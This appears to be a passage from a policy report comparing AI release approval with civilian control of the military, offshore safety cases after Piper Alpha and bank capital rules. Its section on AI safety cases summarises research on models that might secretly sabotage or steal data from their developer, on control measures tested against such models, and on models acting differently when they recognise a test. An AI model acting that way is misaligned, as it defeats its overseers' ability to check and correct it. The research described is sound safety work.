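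Cohen's view seems to have become respectable but not normal practice. *Civil-Military Relations*, from Classics of Strategy and Diplomacy, recounts that Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, called the present "an Eliot Cohen world". Donnelly (2016) replied that the American defence establishment claims to support the energetic oversight Cohen favours but in practice keeps to Huntington's separate spheres.

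### Feaver's account of monitoring and punishment

Huntington relied on officers' professional ethic to keep them obedient, while Feaver relied more on incentives in *Armed Servants* (2003). He treated civilians as a principal and the military as an agent that acts for them and knows more about the work than they do. *Agency Theory*, an essay that applies his ideas to African democracies, compares the civilians to a car owner who can't tell whether the expensive repair a mechanic recommends is necessary. Officers can similarly exaggerate a threat to get a larger budget, or exaggerate the cost of a mission they want to avoid.

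Feaver calls obedience "working" and everything else "shirking", which has little to do with laziness. A general who vigorously pursues a goal that the civilians did not choose is shirking. The agent's choice depends on whether it expects the civilians to find out and, if they do, to punish it. Most earlier writing on principals and agents took punishment for granted, but civilians may be too weak politically to punish a popular general, and attempts to punish officers have set off coups. In simplified form, an agent has reason to shirk if

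*g* > *d* × *s* × *c*

Here *g* is what the agent gains by acting against the principal's wishes, *d* the chance that the principal detects it, *s* the chance that the principal then punishes the agent, and *c* the cost of that punishment to the agent. Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion by skipping a safety test, and the regulator has a one-in-four chance of noticing and fines half the violations it notices. The fine would have to exceed $8 billion to deter the developer. Large fines therefore have little deterrent effect if inspection is weak or officials are reluctant to impose them.

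According to Feaver, civilians can monitor the military in six ways. They can limit what they delegate, for example by writing the rules of engagement, and they can reward good conduct with lighter supervision. They choose which officers to promote. They listen to "fire alarms", or outsiders with an interest in the military's behavior, such as journalists, think tanks and rival services. They send "police patrols" of auditors and hold hearings. They can also take back authority they have delegated. Punishments range from a private rebuke or closer monitoring to budget cuts, early retirement at a lower rank, and prison.

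Most items on this list have an equivalent for AI developers. Rival companies can act as fire alarms, as rival armed services do. Amazon's researchers did so when they reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. That case also shows that the principal needs enough expertise of its own to judge an alarm.

Feaver holds that civilians in a democracy have "the right to be wrong". Officers should argue against a foolish order and then carry it out, because an army that obeys only when it agrees is no longer under civilian control. Applied to AI, this means that a developer is not entitled to make the final decision on a risk to the public just because it knows more. It also means accepting some damaging mistakes by officials, probably including the suspension of Fable 5 in June.

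### Bombing targets in North Vietnam

Even in the United States, civilian leaders sometimes make operational decisions themselves. From March 1965, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers chose targets for Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam. The campaign lasted three years and eight months, and American aircraft flew more than 350,000 combat sorties, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

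The Joint Chiefs had drawn up a list of 94 targets and proposed to attack them in stages. The Pentagon's general counsel found that the list complied with the laws of war, but Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted neither the list nor the stages. They released targets gradually, in packages, and often discussed them at Tuesday lunches in the White House. According to a chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, their aims in bombing as of January 1966 were to slow the movement of men and supplies into the South, bring about negotiations, have something to bargain with, and keep up the South Vietnamese government's morale. Three of those four aims were political, so the choice of targets was partly a political decision.

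A form from January 1967 shows how detailed civilian control became. Walt Rostow's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* presented bombing recommendations from the secretaries of state and defence, with boxes for Johnson to tick. He ticked the box for approval and another that changed "should" to "will". Bad weather then kept aircraft away from six of the nine targets in that round, and the White House had to authorise those targets again in a package approved on 23 February.

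Many officers blamed this system for the campaign's failure. In *Air University Review*, Parks (1982) describes pilots and commanders who complained that civilians restricted both the targets and the manner of attack. The Ashbrook Center says the belief that civilian meddling lost the war is an article of faith in the military.

There are good reasons to doubt that explanation. Before 1968 the Communist forces in the South fought mainly as guerrillas and needed few supplies from outside, so even unrestricted bombing of supply routes might have achieved little. Monsoon weather hampered flying for about half of each year, and the armed services ran their part of the air war inefficiently. *The JCS 94-Target List* (2001), an article in a US Air Force journal, describes the list in its subtitle as a Vietnam myth that still distorts military thought.

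President Nixon's bombing campaigns of 1972 had fewer political restrictions and achieved more. But by then North Vietnam was fighting a conventional war with heavy supply needs, and Nixon wanted only to withdraw without an immediate Communist victory. He had also improved relations with China and the Soviet Union, which made escalation less likely. Because of these other changes, the comparison can't isolate the effect of civilian control.

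Johnson's critics also tend to judge the restrictions only by their military results. He feared that bombing the wrong place could bring China into the war, as had happened in Korea. China never entered on that scale, but nobody can tell whether his caution was the reason. An AI regulator that held back a dangerous model would face a similar problem, since people would see the drawbacks of the delay but could only guess at the disaster it had prevented.

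### Drone strikes and the level of approval

American rules for drone strikes have changed with each administration. President Obama's guidance of May 2013 covered strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", in countries such as Yemen and Somalia where the United States was not fighting a conventional war. Several departments reviewed each proposed target. The head of the agency carrying out the strike could approve it if the departments agreed, but the president decided if they disagreed or if the target was an American. The guidance also required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt.

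Brooks reports that in 2017 President Trump reduced the need for senior officials to approve drone strikes and gave commanders more freedom to kill or capture ordinary fighters as well as leaders. He also declared parts of Yemen and Somalia areas of active hostilities, which gave commanders there greater authority. Describing the campaign against the Islamic State, he said of his officers, "They don't have to call me to get approval to go into battle."

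President Biden's policy of October 2022 returned approval to a higher level. Except in cases such as self-defence, the president had to approve each person before the military or the CIA could add them to the list of targets. In early 2025 the second Trump administration loosened the rules again, giving commanders more freedom to order strikes and raids and widening the range of people they could attack.

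The presidents faced the same kind of enemy with broadly the same weapon, so the changes mostly reflect which error concerned them more. Obama and Biden worried more about killing the wrong person, while Trump worried more about letting a target escape. High-level approval makes it less likely that a strike will kill the wrong person, but it doesn't eliminate the risk. In January 2015, under the strict rules, a CIA strike in Pakistan killed two hostages, an American and an Italian, whose presence the agency had not detected. Senior officials were relying on the same intelligence as the people who proposed the strike.

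It is harder to judge whether delegation did more harm, partly because the military released less information after it gained more freedom. Brooks lists new limits on what the Pentagon disclosed about air strikes in Yemen, Somalia and Libya. In October 2017 the American command in Afghanistan began withholding casualty figures for the local forces it was training, and in April 2019 it stopped assessing how much of the population the Taliban controlled. John Sopko, who oversaw audits of reconstruction there, said almost every measure of success or failure was now secret or no longer collected.

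Delegation needs more reporting than direct approval does, because reports are the main way the principal learns what the agent is doing. Trump's administration reduced the approvals and the public reporting together. A government that left release decisions to AI developers could make the same mistake if it treated disclosure as one more burden to remove.

### Nuclear release authority

American presidents have kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, and no other official has a legal veto. Officers confirm that an order is authentic, but they do not decide whether it is wise.

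Technical locks support the rule, so that civilian control does not depend entirely on obedience. A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops a crew from arming a weapon until the crew receives the code from higher up. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, where he feared that an ally or a local commander might use one without permission.

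Even here, presidents have sometimes delegated. President Eisenhower gave certain commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him. Feaver, who also wrote a book about control of these weapons, calls the problem the "always/never" dilemma. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never otherwise, and a measure that helps meet one requirement usually makes the other harder to meet. A lock that prevents an unauthorised launch might also prevent an authorised one if the enemy destroys the communications first.

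A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about half an hour, which leaves the president only minutes to decide. The president can decide that quickly because planners prepare a menu of attack options in peacetime, and an aide with the means to identify the president and transmit an order is always nearby. Similarly, AI regulators would probably need much less time to approve a frontier model if they had already agreed on the tests, the thresholds and the response to each result. In the summer of 2026, American officials seem to have worked out most of these details while developers waited.

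The nuclear case also shows the main danger of concentrating approval. If the president is wrong, no one can lawfully stop the order. An authority that approves AI models would need an appeals process or a second decision-maker, which is easier to arrange when the deadline is weeks away.

### Which decisions civilians keep

By contrast, no president could individually examine the ordinary strikes in a large war. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, according to *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, 2026). *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in the first 24 hours, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting system made by Palantir, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds.

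| Decision | Who approves | How many | Time available | Possible cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes in a large war | Commanders, under rules set in advance | Thousands in weeks | Often minutes or hours | Deaths, usually local |
| Bombing targets in North Vietnam | The president and a few advisers | Small packages | Days or weeks | Deaths, and war with another great power |
| Drone strikes outside war zones | The president, agency heads or commanders, depending on the year | Dozens or hundreds a year | Often days, sometimes minutes | Deaths, and a diplomatic crisis |
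| Use of nuclear weapons | The president alone | None since 1945 | Possibly minutes | Millions of deaths |

Civilians keep the decisions whose consequences could spread far beyond the target, provided there are few enough such decisions to examine. Irreversibility alone does not explain who decides, because nobody can undo any of these strikes. Short deadlines make approval harder, but the nuclear case shows that preparation can partly make up for this. A large number of decisions is harder to overcome, because even a well-prepared president does not have time to consider a thousand targets a day.

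AI releases more closely resemble the military decisions that civilians keep for themselves. A handful of developers release perhaps a few dozen frontier models a year, and a delay of some weeks rarely leads to deaths. The worst consequences could reach people in many countries. By this pattern, the military comparison supports requiring approval for the most dangerous releases, although it was meant to support goal-setting instead. It better supports delegating the thousands of smaller decisions inside a company, such as how to train a model, filter its data or respond to a new jailbreak.

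Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, would put the main control earlier still. In his example, a report links a white van to a threat in a combat zone. A soldier who sees one must decide quickly, on weak evidence, whether to risk missing an attacker or killing a family. Santoro argues that senior people should decide in advance how to balance those errors and build that decision into AI targeting systems. Operators would then watch for signs that a system was failing generally, rather than overrule it case by case.

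His case depends heavily on time pressure, so it applies less to releases. An official with three weeks to test a model has far more time to decide than a soldier under fire. But his point about setting the balance in advance also applies to approval.

### The trade-off between competence and control

A principal delegates to an agent for its expertise, but close supervision can reduce the value of that expertise. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) examines this problem in the American government's dealings with private companies that work on autonomous weapons. A state wants companies skilled and independent enough to invent things, but that independence also lets them neglect what the state wants, develop something it does not want, or sell the result to a rival.

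Johansen and Kruck's theory predicts which form of control a state will prefer. When technology changes slowly and rivalry between states is moderate, officials pool resources with companies. When technology changes fast, they prefer soft regulation, meaning voluntary codes and loose contracts, because private experts know most and officials fear slowing them down. When rivalry is strong, they favor building the capacity inside the state. When technology changes fast and rivalry is also strong, they turn to hard regulation, with binding rules, monitoring and sanctions. Johansen and Kruck find that the United States has moved through all four forms in recent decades because each left policymakers dissatisfied.

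In 2026, frontier AI is changing fast and rivalry between states is strong, so the theory predicts hard regulation. The American record only partly fits. Within four months, the government announced a voluntary review, used a binding order to shut down two models, and then signed an accord without penalties. This looks more like the restlessness the theory describes than a settled choice of any form.

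A government that controls developers tightly could lose some of the competence it wants to use. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former employee of a frontier developer who writes as jhallard, describes a thought experiment in which the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. The company delivers the altered model, but takes twice as long as usual. Senior researchers leave, investors worry about further interference, and customers move to competitors. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. The details are invented, so this is not evidence of what would happen. But the mechanism is plausible, because much of a developer's skill consists of unwritten knowledge held by a few people who can easily find other jobs.

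The scenario concerns orders about how to build a model, but approving releases does not require such orders. A regulator can test a finished model and refuse to approve it while leaving its design to the company. The main drawbacks would then be delay and extra testing, which are much less likely to drive out the researchers.

Delegation can also weaken the principal's own competence. The FAA delegated so much of the 737 MAX's certification that few of its engineers understood the system that caused the crashes. A government that leaves all testing to developers saves money at first, but may lose the staff it needs to tell a good safety plan from a bad one.

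### How developers differ from officers

American officers swear an oath when they join and repeat it at each promotion, according to a National Defense University course reader for senior officers. They also spend their careers in an institution that teaches deference to civilians. In a 2013 survey that Brooks cites, however, 23 per cent of retired officers who had held senior posts thought an officer should resist carrying out an unwise order even at the risk of a court-martial, and 63 per cent thought the officer should resign in protest. These officers were describing exceptions to a strong norm. AI executives must follow the law like everyone else, but they have no comparable duty to obey elected officials.

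The government also chooses its generals and can dismiss them. It cannot normally choose or remove a developer's chief executive, so it lacks one of the less intrusive methods of control Feaver describes, selecting agents who are likely to behave well. A dismissed general loses control of the military's weapons, but an AI company keeps its model weights, which it owns, and its computers, which it owns or leases, after a dispute with the government. The company's money comes from customers and investors, so a budget cut threatens it only to the extent that the government is a customer.

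Officers have their own interests, including larger budgets and fewer civilian visitors, but they do not share in the profits from an operation, whereas a developer profits from a release and competes with others that may release first. In the inequality above, *g* is therefore much larger for a developer than for a general. The president also commands the whole US Army, but however obedient American companies became, some developers would be in China, outside the American government's reach.

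Feaver thought his theory worked only where the military accepts that civilians may punish it. *Agency Theory* argues that monitoring and punishment can work without such acceptance if the principal has other means of pressure. In Africa, for example, regional organisations can suspend or sanction a country after a coup. If this is right, a regulator doesn't need developers to be deferential as long as it has leverage they cannot easily escape, such as control over access to a large market. For foreign developers, it would need the cooperation of other governments.

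Some of the differences make developers easier to control than armies. Developers have no troops, so punishing them carries no risk of a coup. Courts can order them to pay for harm, which gives injured people a way to act when officials do not. A country has one army but several frontier developers, so its government can switch to another developer if one proves unreliable. These advantages help a government punish a developer after the fact, but they cannot reverse the publication of a model's weights.

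Nuclear weapons have technical locks, but model weights have no reliable equivalent. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), states can notice when reactors, fuel or scientists move across borders, but little can stop the spread of an openly released model. A lock is conceivable for a hosted model, but the developer would control it.

### Arms manufacturers as a closer parallel

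An AI developer has more in common with Lockheed Martin or Boeing's defence division than with the army. Arms manufacturers, like AI developers, are private, seek profit and know more about their products than the officials who deal with them. Governments do not just set goals for arms manufacturers and leave the rest to them.

The Pentagon has traditionally taken a major weapons programme through three formal milestones. Officials decide first whether to spend money on reducing the technical risks, then whether to approve full engineering development, and finally whether to approve production. American law also prevents most major programmes from going into full production until the weapon has completed realistic operational tests and the Pentagon's independent testing office has reported on them. The state thus approves the weapon in stages, then delegates its use to commanders under general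 rules.

The rules for autonomous weapons make a similar division. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but, as Santoro points out, it does not require a person to approve each use of force. It does require senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before the military puts them into service. If a frontier model is more like a weapon than a military operation, releasing it corresponds to putting the weapon into service, a decision the state keeps.

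This parallel has limits too. The Pentagon writes the requirements for a fighter aircraft, pays for its development and is often its only lawful domestic buyer, so the manufacturer cannot proceed without it. A frontier developer writes its own requirements, raises its own money and sells mainly to civilians. The government can refuse a weapons programme simply because it is the customer, but it would have to create a similar power over AI releases by law.

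Staged approval is also slow. Major weapons can take a decade or more, and delays and cost overruns are common despite the reviews. AI oversight could use a few decision points, each with its own evidence, without taking as long. *Certified Safe* already takes roughly this approach, with authorisations before training and before deployment.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed that a developer can also set terms for the state. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to loosen its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the Trump administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred it from federal contracts, according to *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026).

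The Pentagon's supporters appealed to the principle of civilian control. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, calls this principle entirely defensible, noting that Raytheon does not tell the Pentagon which targets to hit with its missiles. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) objected that a few unaccountable companies had gained an effective veto over how the country could use AI. According to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), the legal difficulty is that the state remains accountable for military action even when a supplier's system sets some of the limits.

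Feaver's right to be wrong supports part of this position. Elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and a company should not be able to overrule them during an operation. But the principle does not entitle the government to any particular company's product. An officer has a duty to obey lawful orders, but a supplier that refuses to sell on certain terms is normally just declining a contract, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else.

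The government's choice of punishment was more questionable than its principle. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth invoked a law meant for foreign threats to defence systems, which officials had previously applied to companies such as China's Huawei. Small Wars Journal reports that Anthropic sued on 9 March, calling the action unlawful. The government had made two designations under different laws. A federal court in California has since found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, and a federal appeals court has upheld the other, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

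Toh and Mullins judge that the Pentagon won the immediate fight, because it made deals with other AI companies that appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. But winning left the military less capable. It had trouble removing Claude from critical systems, and in late October it was still unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement. Competition between developers gives a government leverage only if it can switch developers without losing an ability it needs, and the Pentagon became dependent on Claude before it settled the terms of use.

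## Offshore oil and gas after Piper Alpha

British law leaves the safety of an oil platform mainly to the company that runs it, but the company may not start production until a regulator accepts its written explanation of why the platform is safe enough. Britain began replacing detailed workplace rules with goals in 1974, and it added this approval requirement offshore after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

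### From detailed rules to goals

Around 1970, nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations governed safety at work in Britain. Lawmakers had written many of them in response to individual accidents. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens, a former minister who had run the coal industry, reported that there was too much law of the wrong type. According to *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022), the committee found that new regulations took an average of five years to go from first draft to law. It also found that only one in six of the accidents that factories reported involved a breach of a specific rule, so perfect compliance would not have prevented most of them. The rules covered machine guards, lighting and ventilation, but neglected training and the way companies organised their work.

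The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* replaced this approach with a general duty. Every employer must ensure the safety of its workers, and of other people its work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 40, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, so a prosecutor does not have to show what else the company should have done.

Ten years later, chemical plants that handled very dangerous substances also had to produce a safety case. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), could keep demanding improvements but did not formally accept the safety case. Cullen (1996) recalls in *The Development of Safety Legislation* that HSE's advisers feared a licence would shift responsibility from the company to the state and discourage innovation.

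The new approach barely reached the North Sea. The government extended the 1974 Act offshore in 1977 but let the Department of Energy administer it, and the department kept to narrow technical rules from 1971, according to The Independent. Platform operators therefore had a general legal duty, but their regulator mostly inspected equipment.

### What the inspectors missed

On 6 July 1988 the night shift on Piper Alpha, a platform run by Occidental Petroleum, tried to start a spare pump. They did not know that other workers had removed a safety valve from the pump's pipework and fitted a metal cover that was not leak-tight. Gas condensate escaped and exploded, and the fire later burst the gas pipelines that ran through the platform. Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes or hoses or jumped into the sea, according to Vielvoye (1990).

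Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, traced the leak to two failures of management. The day shift had not told the next shift what it had taken apart, and the platform's permit system, which was meant to keep equipment under repair out of use, worked badly. In a 2018 speech, Cullen recalled that the same weaknesses had contributed to a worker's death nine months before the disaster. Consultants had warned the company in 1986 that a long gas fire would be almost impossible to fight.

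Government inspectors had visited the platform the month before. Cullen called their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". The inspectorate was short of staff, but he doubted that more staff would have been enough, because checking a sample of equipment cannot show whether one shift talks to the next. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, told Parliament that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, while the minister said there were 60 inspectors by 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

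Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. It moved responsibility for offshore safety to HSE and replaced most of the detailed rules with goals. Cullen kept some strict requirements, such as emergency shutdown valves, where he thought only one solution would do. He considered the hazards offshore exceptional, so he also asked for formal acceptance of each safety case, which the rules for chemical plants did not require.

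### How a platform gets its safety case accepted

The current rules are in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. For oil and gas, HSE and the responsible minister act together as the authority. The company sends them a notice of a new platform's design early enough that it can still change the design in response to their comments.

The company then writes the safety case. It must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, estimate how likely each accident is and how bad it would be, and describe the measures that will control the risk. It also has to show that its management and internal audits are good enough to keep those measures working, a requirement that addresses what went wrong on Piper Alpha. An independent verifier examines the equipment that safety depends on and may not check anything it has been responsible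 for. This is stricter than the American arrangement in which Boeing's own employees acted for the aviation regulator. However, the company chooses the verifier, and the verifier reports to the company.

The company must submit the case at least six months before production starts, unless the authority agrees to a shorter period. It may not operate the platform until the authority accepts the case. Acceptance makes the company's own procedures binding, and failing to follow them is a crime. Cullen described the result as "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". The authority must also accept any material change, and the company must review the whole case at least every five years. If the company will not make revisions that satisfy the authority, the authority can suspend the case and stop the platform from operating.

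Before drilling a well, the company must give the authority separate notice, normally 21 days in advance, and it may not begin if the authority objects. The regime combines three of the forms of regulation described in the opening section: goals for the design, approval for the platform, and notice with a waiting period for each well. The offshore authority judges whether the company's argument is sound, whereas the FDA analyses trial data itself.

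### The meaning of "reasonably practicable"

The test comes from a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The court told the owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Safety engineers call the result "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In symbols, a company may omit a measure if

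*C* > *D* × *B*

Here *C* is the cost of the measure, *B* is the value of the harm it would prevent, and *D* is a disproportion factor that is greater than 1 and rises with the risk.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* applies this to a chemical plant that will run for 25 years and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. The values are in 2003 prices.

| Harm if the plant explodes | Number of people | Value for each | Expected harm over 25 years |
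|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. At that factor, the company would have to take a measure costing £50,000 but not one costing £1 million. This limit depends heavily on the estimated chance of an explosion, and would be about £9.3 million if that chance were 1 in 1,000 a year.

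HSE restricts how companies use such calculations. Companies cannot use them to justify an intolerable risk or to ignore established good practice. They also cannot count oil as lost if they can still pump it after the repair. An AI developer would have a better case for counting a delay as a loss, because a model may be out of date within months.

The regulator, HSE, published its limits of tolerable risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. A worker should face at most roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year, and the limit for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000. HSE regards risks below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Companies must reduce risks between these levels as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also treats an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance of happening is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

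### Deepwater Horizon

The United States regulated offshore drilling through detailed rules and permits for individual wells. An oil company had to apply to the Minerals Management Service before drilling and again whenever it wanted to change the plan. The agency also made companies test their safety equipment, but mostly relied on the companies' own records of the tests. At one large company in the Gulf of Mexico, the agency's inspectors witnessed 9.3 per cent of 78,813 tests in a year, according to the National Academies.

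In April 2010 BP was preparing to leave its Macondo well until it was ready to produce oil. It asked permission to set a cement plug unusually deep, more than 3,000 feet below the seabed, which meant first replacing a great deal of heavy drilling fluid with lighter seawater. An official approved the request in less than 90 minutes. The rules did not require a pressure test to check whether the well was sealed, or explain how to carry one out.

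The crew tested the well on 20 April. Cullen recounts that the pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, a clear sign that the well was leaking, but the crew assumed the cement had worked and looked for other explanations. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history.

President Obama's national commission concluded in its 2011 report, *Deep Water*, that the causes lay in the management of the whole industry as well as one crew's decisions. It found that the agency lacked the money and engineering expertise to oversee deepwater drilling, and that its job of collecting oil revenue conflicted with safety. The Conversation's *The oil industry has yet to learn lessons of Piper Alpha* quotes the commission's criticism that rapid development had taken priority over safety. The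 commission recommended an approach based on the risks of each facility, similar to the North Sea safety case.

The Macondo blowout shows the risk of relying on approval as well as on detailed rules. The government approved the procedure that preceded the blowout, but its official lacked the time and evidence to judge it. Safety cases do not guarantee a better result either. Australia already required them offshore when its Montara well blew out in 2009.

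### Whether safety cases reduced accidents

No fire or explosion on a British platform since 1988 has killed nearly as many people as Piper Alpha. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because none before Piper Alpha had either. The most detailed early study is HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). It reports that companies calculated that planned safety work on 13 installations would cut expected deaths from four a year to 1.19, a fall of about 70 per cent.

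Seven of the 13 started above HSE's risk limit of 1 in 1,000 for a worker, and the work was predicted to bring six of them below it. The seventh was a normally unmanned platform, and its figure probably overstates the danger to occasional visitors because it assumes continuous exposure. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the predicted reduction in risk. The companies made these predictions themselves, and HSE acknowledged that other new rules, commercial changes and the shock of the disaster had also prompted improvements.

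The regulations cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Managers mostly supported them but complained about paperwork, and HSE's own records partly support that complaint. In a limited sample, only about 10 per cent of its assessors' written concerns led to physical or significant management changes. The rest led to clearer explanations or more information. Still, some of the changes mattered. One company replaced six mooring lines, and another withdrew its rig from the British market after failing to show that the risks were tolerable. HSE also argued that companies had fixed many problems before submitting their cases because they knew assessors would read them closely, which is plausible but hard to measure.

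Inspectors later found that an accepted safety case did not ensure good maintenance. Steve Walker of HSE's offshore division told Offshore Technology that standards varied widely even within the same company. HSE later warned that gas leaks had brought some operators "perilously close to disaster", according to The Press and Journal. Charles Woolfson, a longstanding critic of the industry, blamed goal-setting itself. He argued that companies dismissed specific targets as old-fashioned and used the language of goals to keep wide discretion.

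### The danger of arguing for safety

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a military aircraft. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case should have caught the danger. BAE Systems, which wrote most of the case, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". Officials and an independent adviser accepted it. Everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they merely documented what they already believed.

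Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the format encourages this. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She wanted them to look for ways the system could cause harm instead. She also noted that there was little careful research on whether safety cases work.

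Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the people who use the equipment write them, and rename them "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who also defend safety cases, changed the method. Their Assurance 2.0 requires authors to record "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong, and answer each one. These replies meet part of Leveson's objection. The Macondo crew had no safety case to defend and still explained away a failed test, so the tendency to explain away bad results does not come only from the format. But a company that will lose money if the authority refuses its case has a strong reason to choose weak defeaters, so someone outside the company has to look for stronger ones.

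### Safety cases for frontier models

Researchers have started to write safety cases for AI, mostly for hypothetical systems. The simplest argue that a model is unable to cause the harm in question. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) presents tests of whether a model could secretly work against its developer, and argues that a model that fails them almost certainly could not do severe damage in this way. An argument of this kind holds only until a model passes the tests. The leading developers can no longer make one about cyberattacks, because their models can already find serious flaws in major operating systems.

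A developer with a capable model has to argue that its safeguards will hold. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer and colleagues have testers measure how much effort it takes to get round the safeguards, then estimate how many would-be attackers that effort would deter. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that might itself try to steal data from the company using it. Testers build a version that does try, to see whether the company's controls stop it. The argument fails if the testers' version is less capable than the real model could be, or if the controls work less well in actual use than in the tests.

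Anthropic has applied this kind of reasoning to its own models. In a 2025 report, it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an independent research organisation, broadly agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. These reports are more useful to an outside critic than the general frameworks that AI laws require developers to publish, because they contain testable claims about a particular model. But Anthropic published the Opus 4 report months after releasing the model, and did not need any authority to accept it.

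Offshore engineers can put numbers into their arguments because they know roughly how often pipes leak, how often leaks ignite and how long steel lasts in a fire. Cullen had the regulator keep a database of leaks and ignitions to improve these estimates. Nobody has comparable figures for how often a frontier model will pursue a goal its developer did not intend, and there is no accepted account of what causes this or which tests would reveal it. Unlike steel, a model may also recognise a test and act differently. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to attach numbers to a safety case about cyberattacks. They found the numbers hard to establish, but the attempt improved the argument.

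The "reasonably practicable" test gives a regulator little help with the worst risks unless there is evidence of how likely they are. Suppose a release could lead to a catastrophe that kills a million people, and a safeguard would eliminate the risk. At HSE's 2003 value for a life and a disproportion factor of 10, the developer should spend up to about £13 million on the safeguard if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, and up to £13 billion if it is one in a thousand. A leading developer could easily afford the first sum, but the second would rule out many releases.

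The offshore approach could still help with ordinary precautions, because HSE expects companies to follow good practice without calculating its benefits each time. An AI regulator could make the strongest safeguards in common use the minimum, and require any developer that omitted one to prove that its alternative was at least as effective.

A six-month wait, like the FDA's reviews, would be too long for AI, but the rules for wells suggest a faster method. An authority could accept a developer's case for a family of models, then require short notice of each new version and a fresh acceptance only for a material change. The 2015 regulations classify some changes in advance. Moving a production platform to a new location is a material change, and drilling another well is not. An AI authority would need its own list of material changes, and developers would have a strong incentive to keep it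 short.

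## Bank capital rules and banks' own risk models

A bank has to meet a numerical requirement, whereas an oil company has to persuade its regulator with an argument. Regulators require a bank to fund its lending with a minimum amount of its owners' money, called capital, and many large banks calculate that minimum using their own risk models. A developer that tests its own AI model against a capability threshold is in much the same position. Economists have checked the banks' measurements against thousands of real loans.

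### How the rule works

Most of the money a bank lends comes from depositors and other lenders. When borrowers default, the loss falls first on the bank's capital, which is the money its owners have put in or left in. Once the capital is gone, depositors lose money, or the state pays to protect them. Because owners keep the profits but can leave part of the losses to others, they tend to prefer less capital than is safe for everyone else.

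In 1988 central banks and supervisors meeting in Basel agreed on a common minimum for bank capital. They sorted assets into a few groups, gave each group a risk weight between 0 and 100 per cent, and required banks to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of the weighted total. Ordinary company loans all had a weight of 100 per cent, so a bank needed no more capital for a loan to a shaky firm than for a loan to a solid one, and the shaky firm paid more interest.

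The next agreement, Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's risk. The main estimate is the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a formula written by regulators turns it into a risk weight. A bank's supervisor had to approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model for at least three years. The bank then had to check the model against actual defaults every year.

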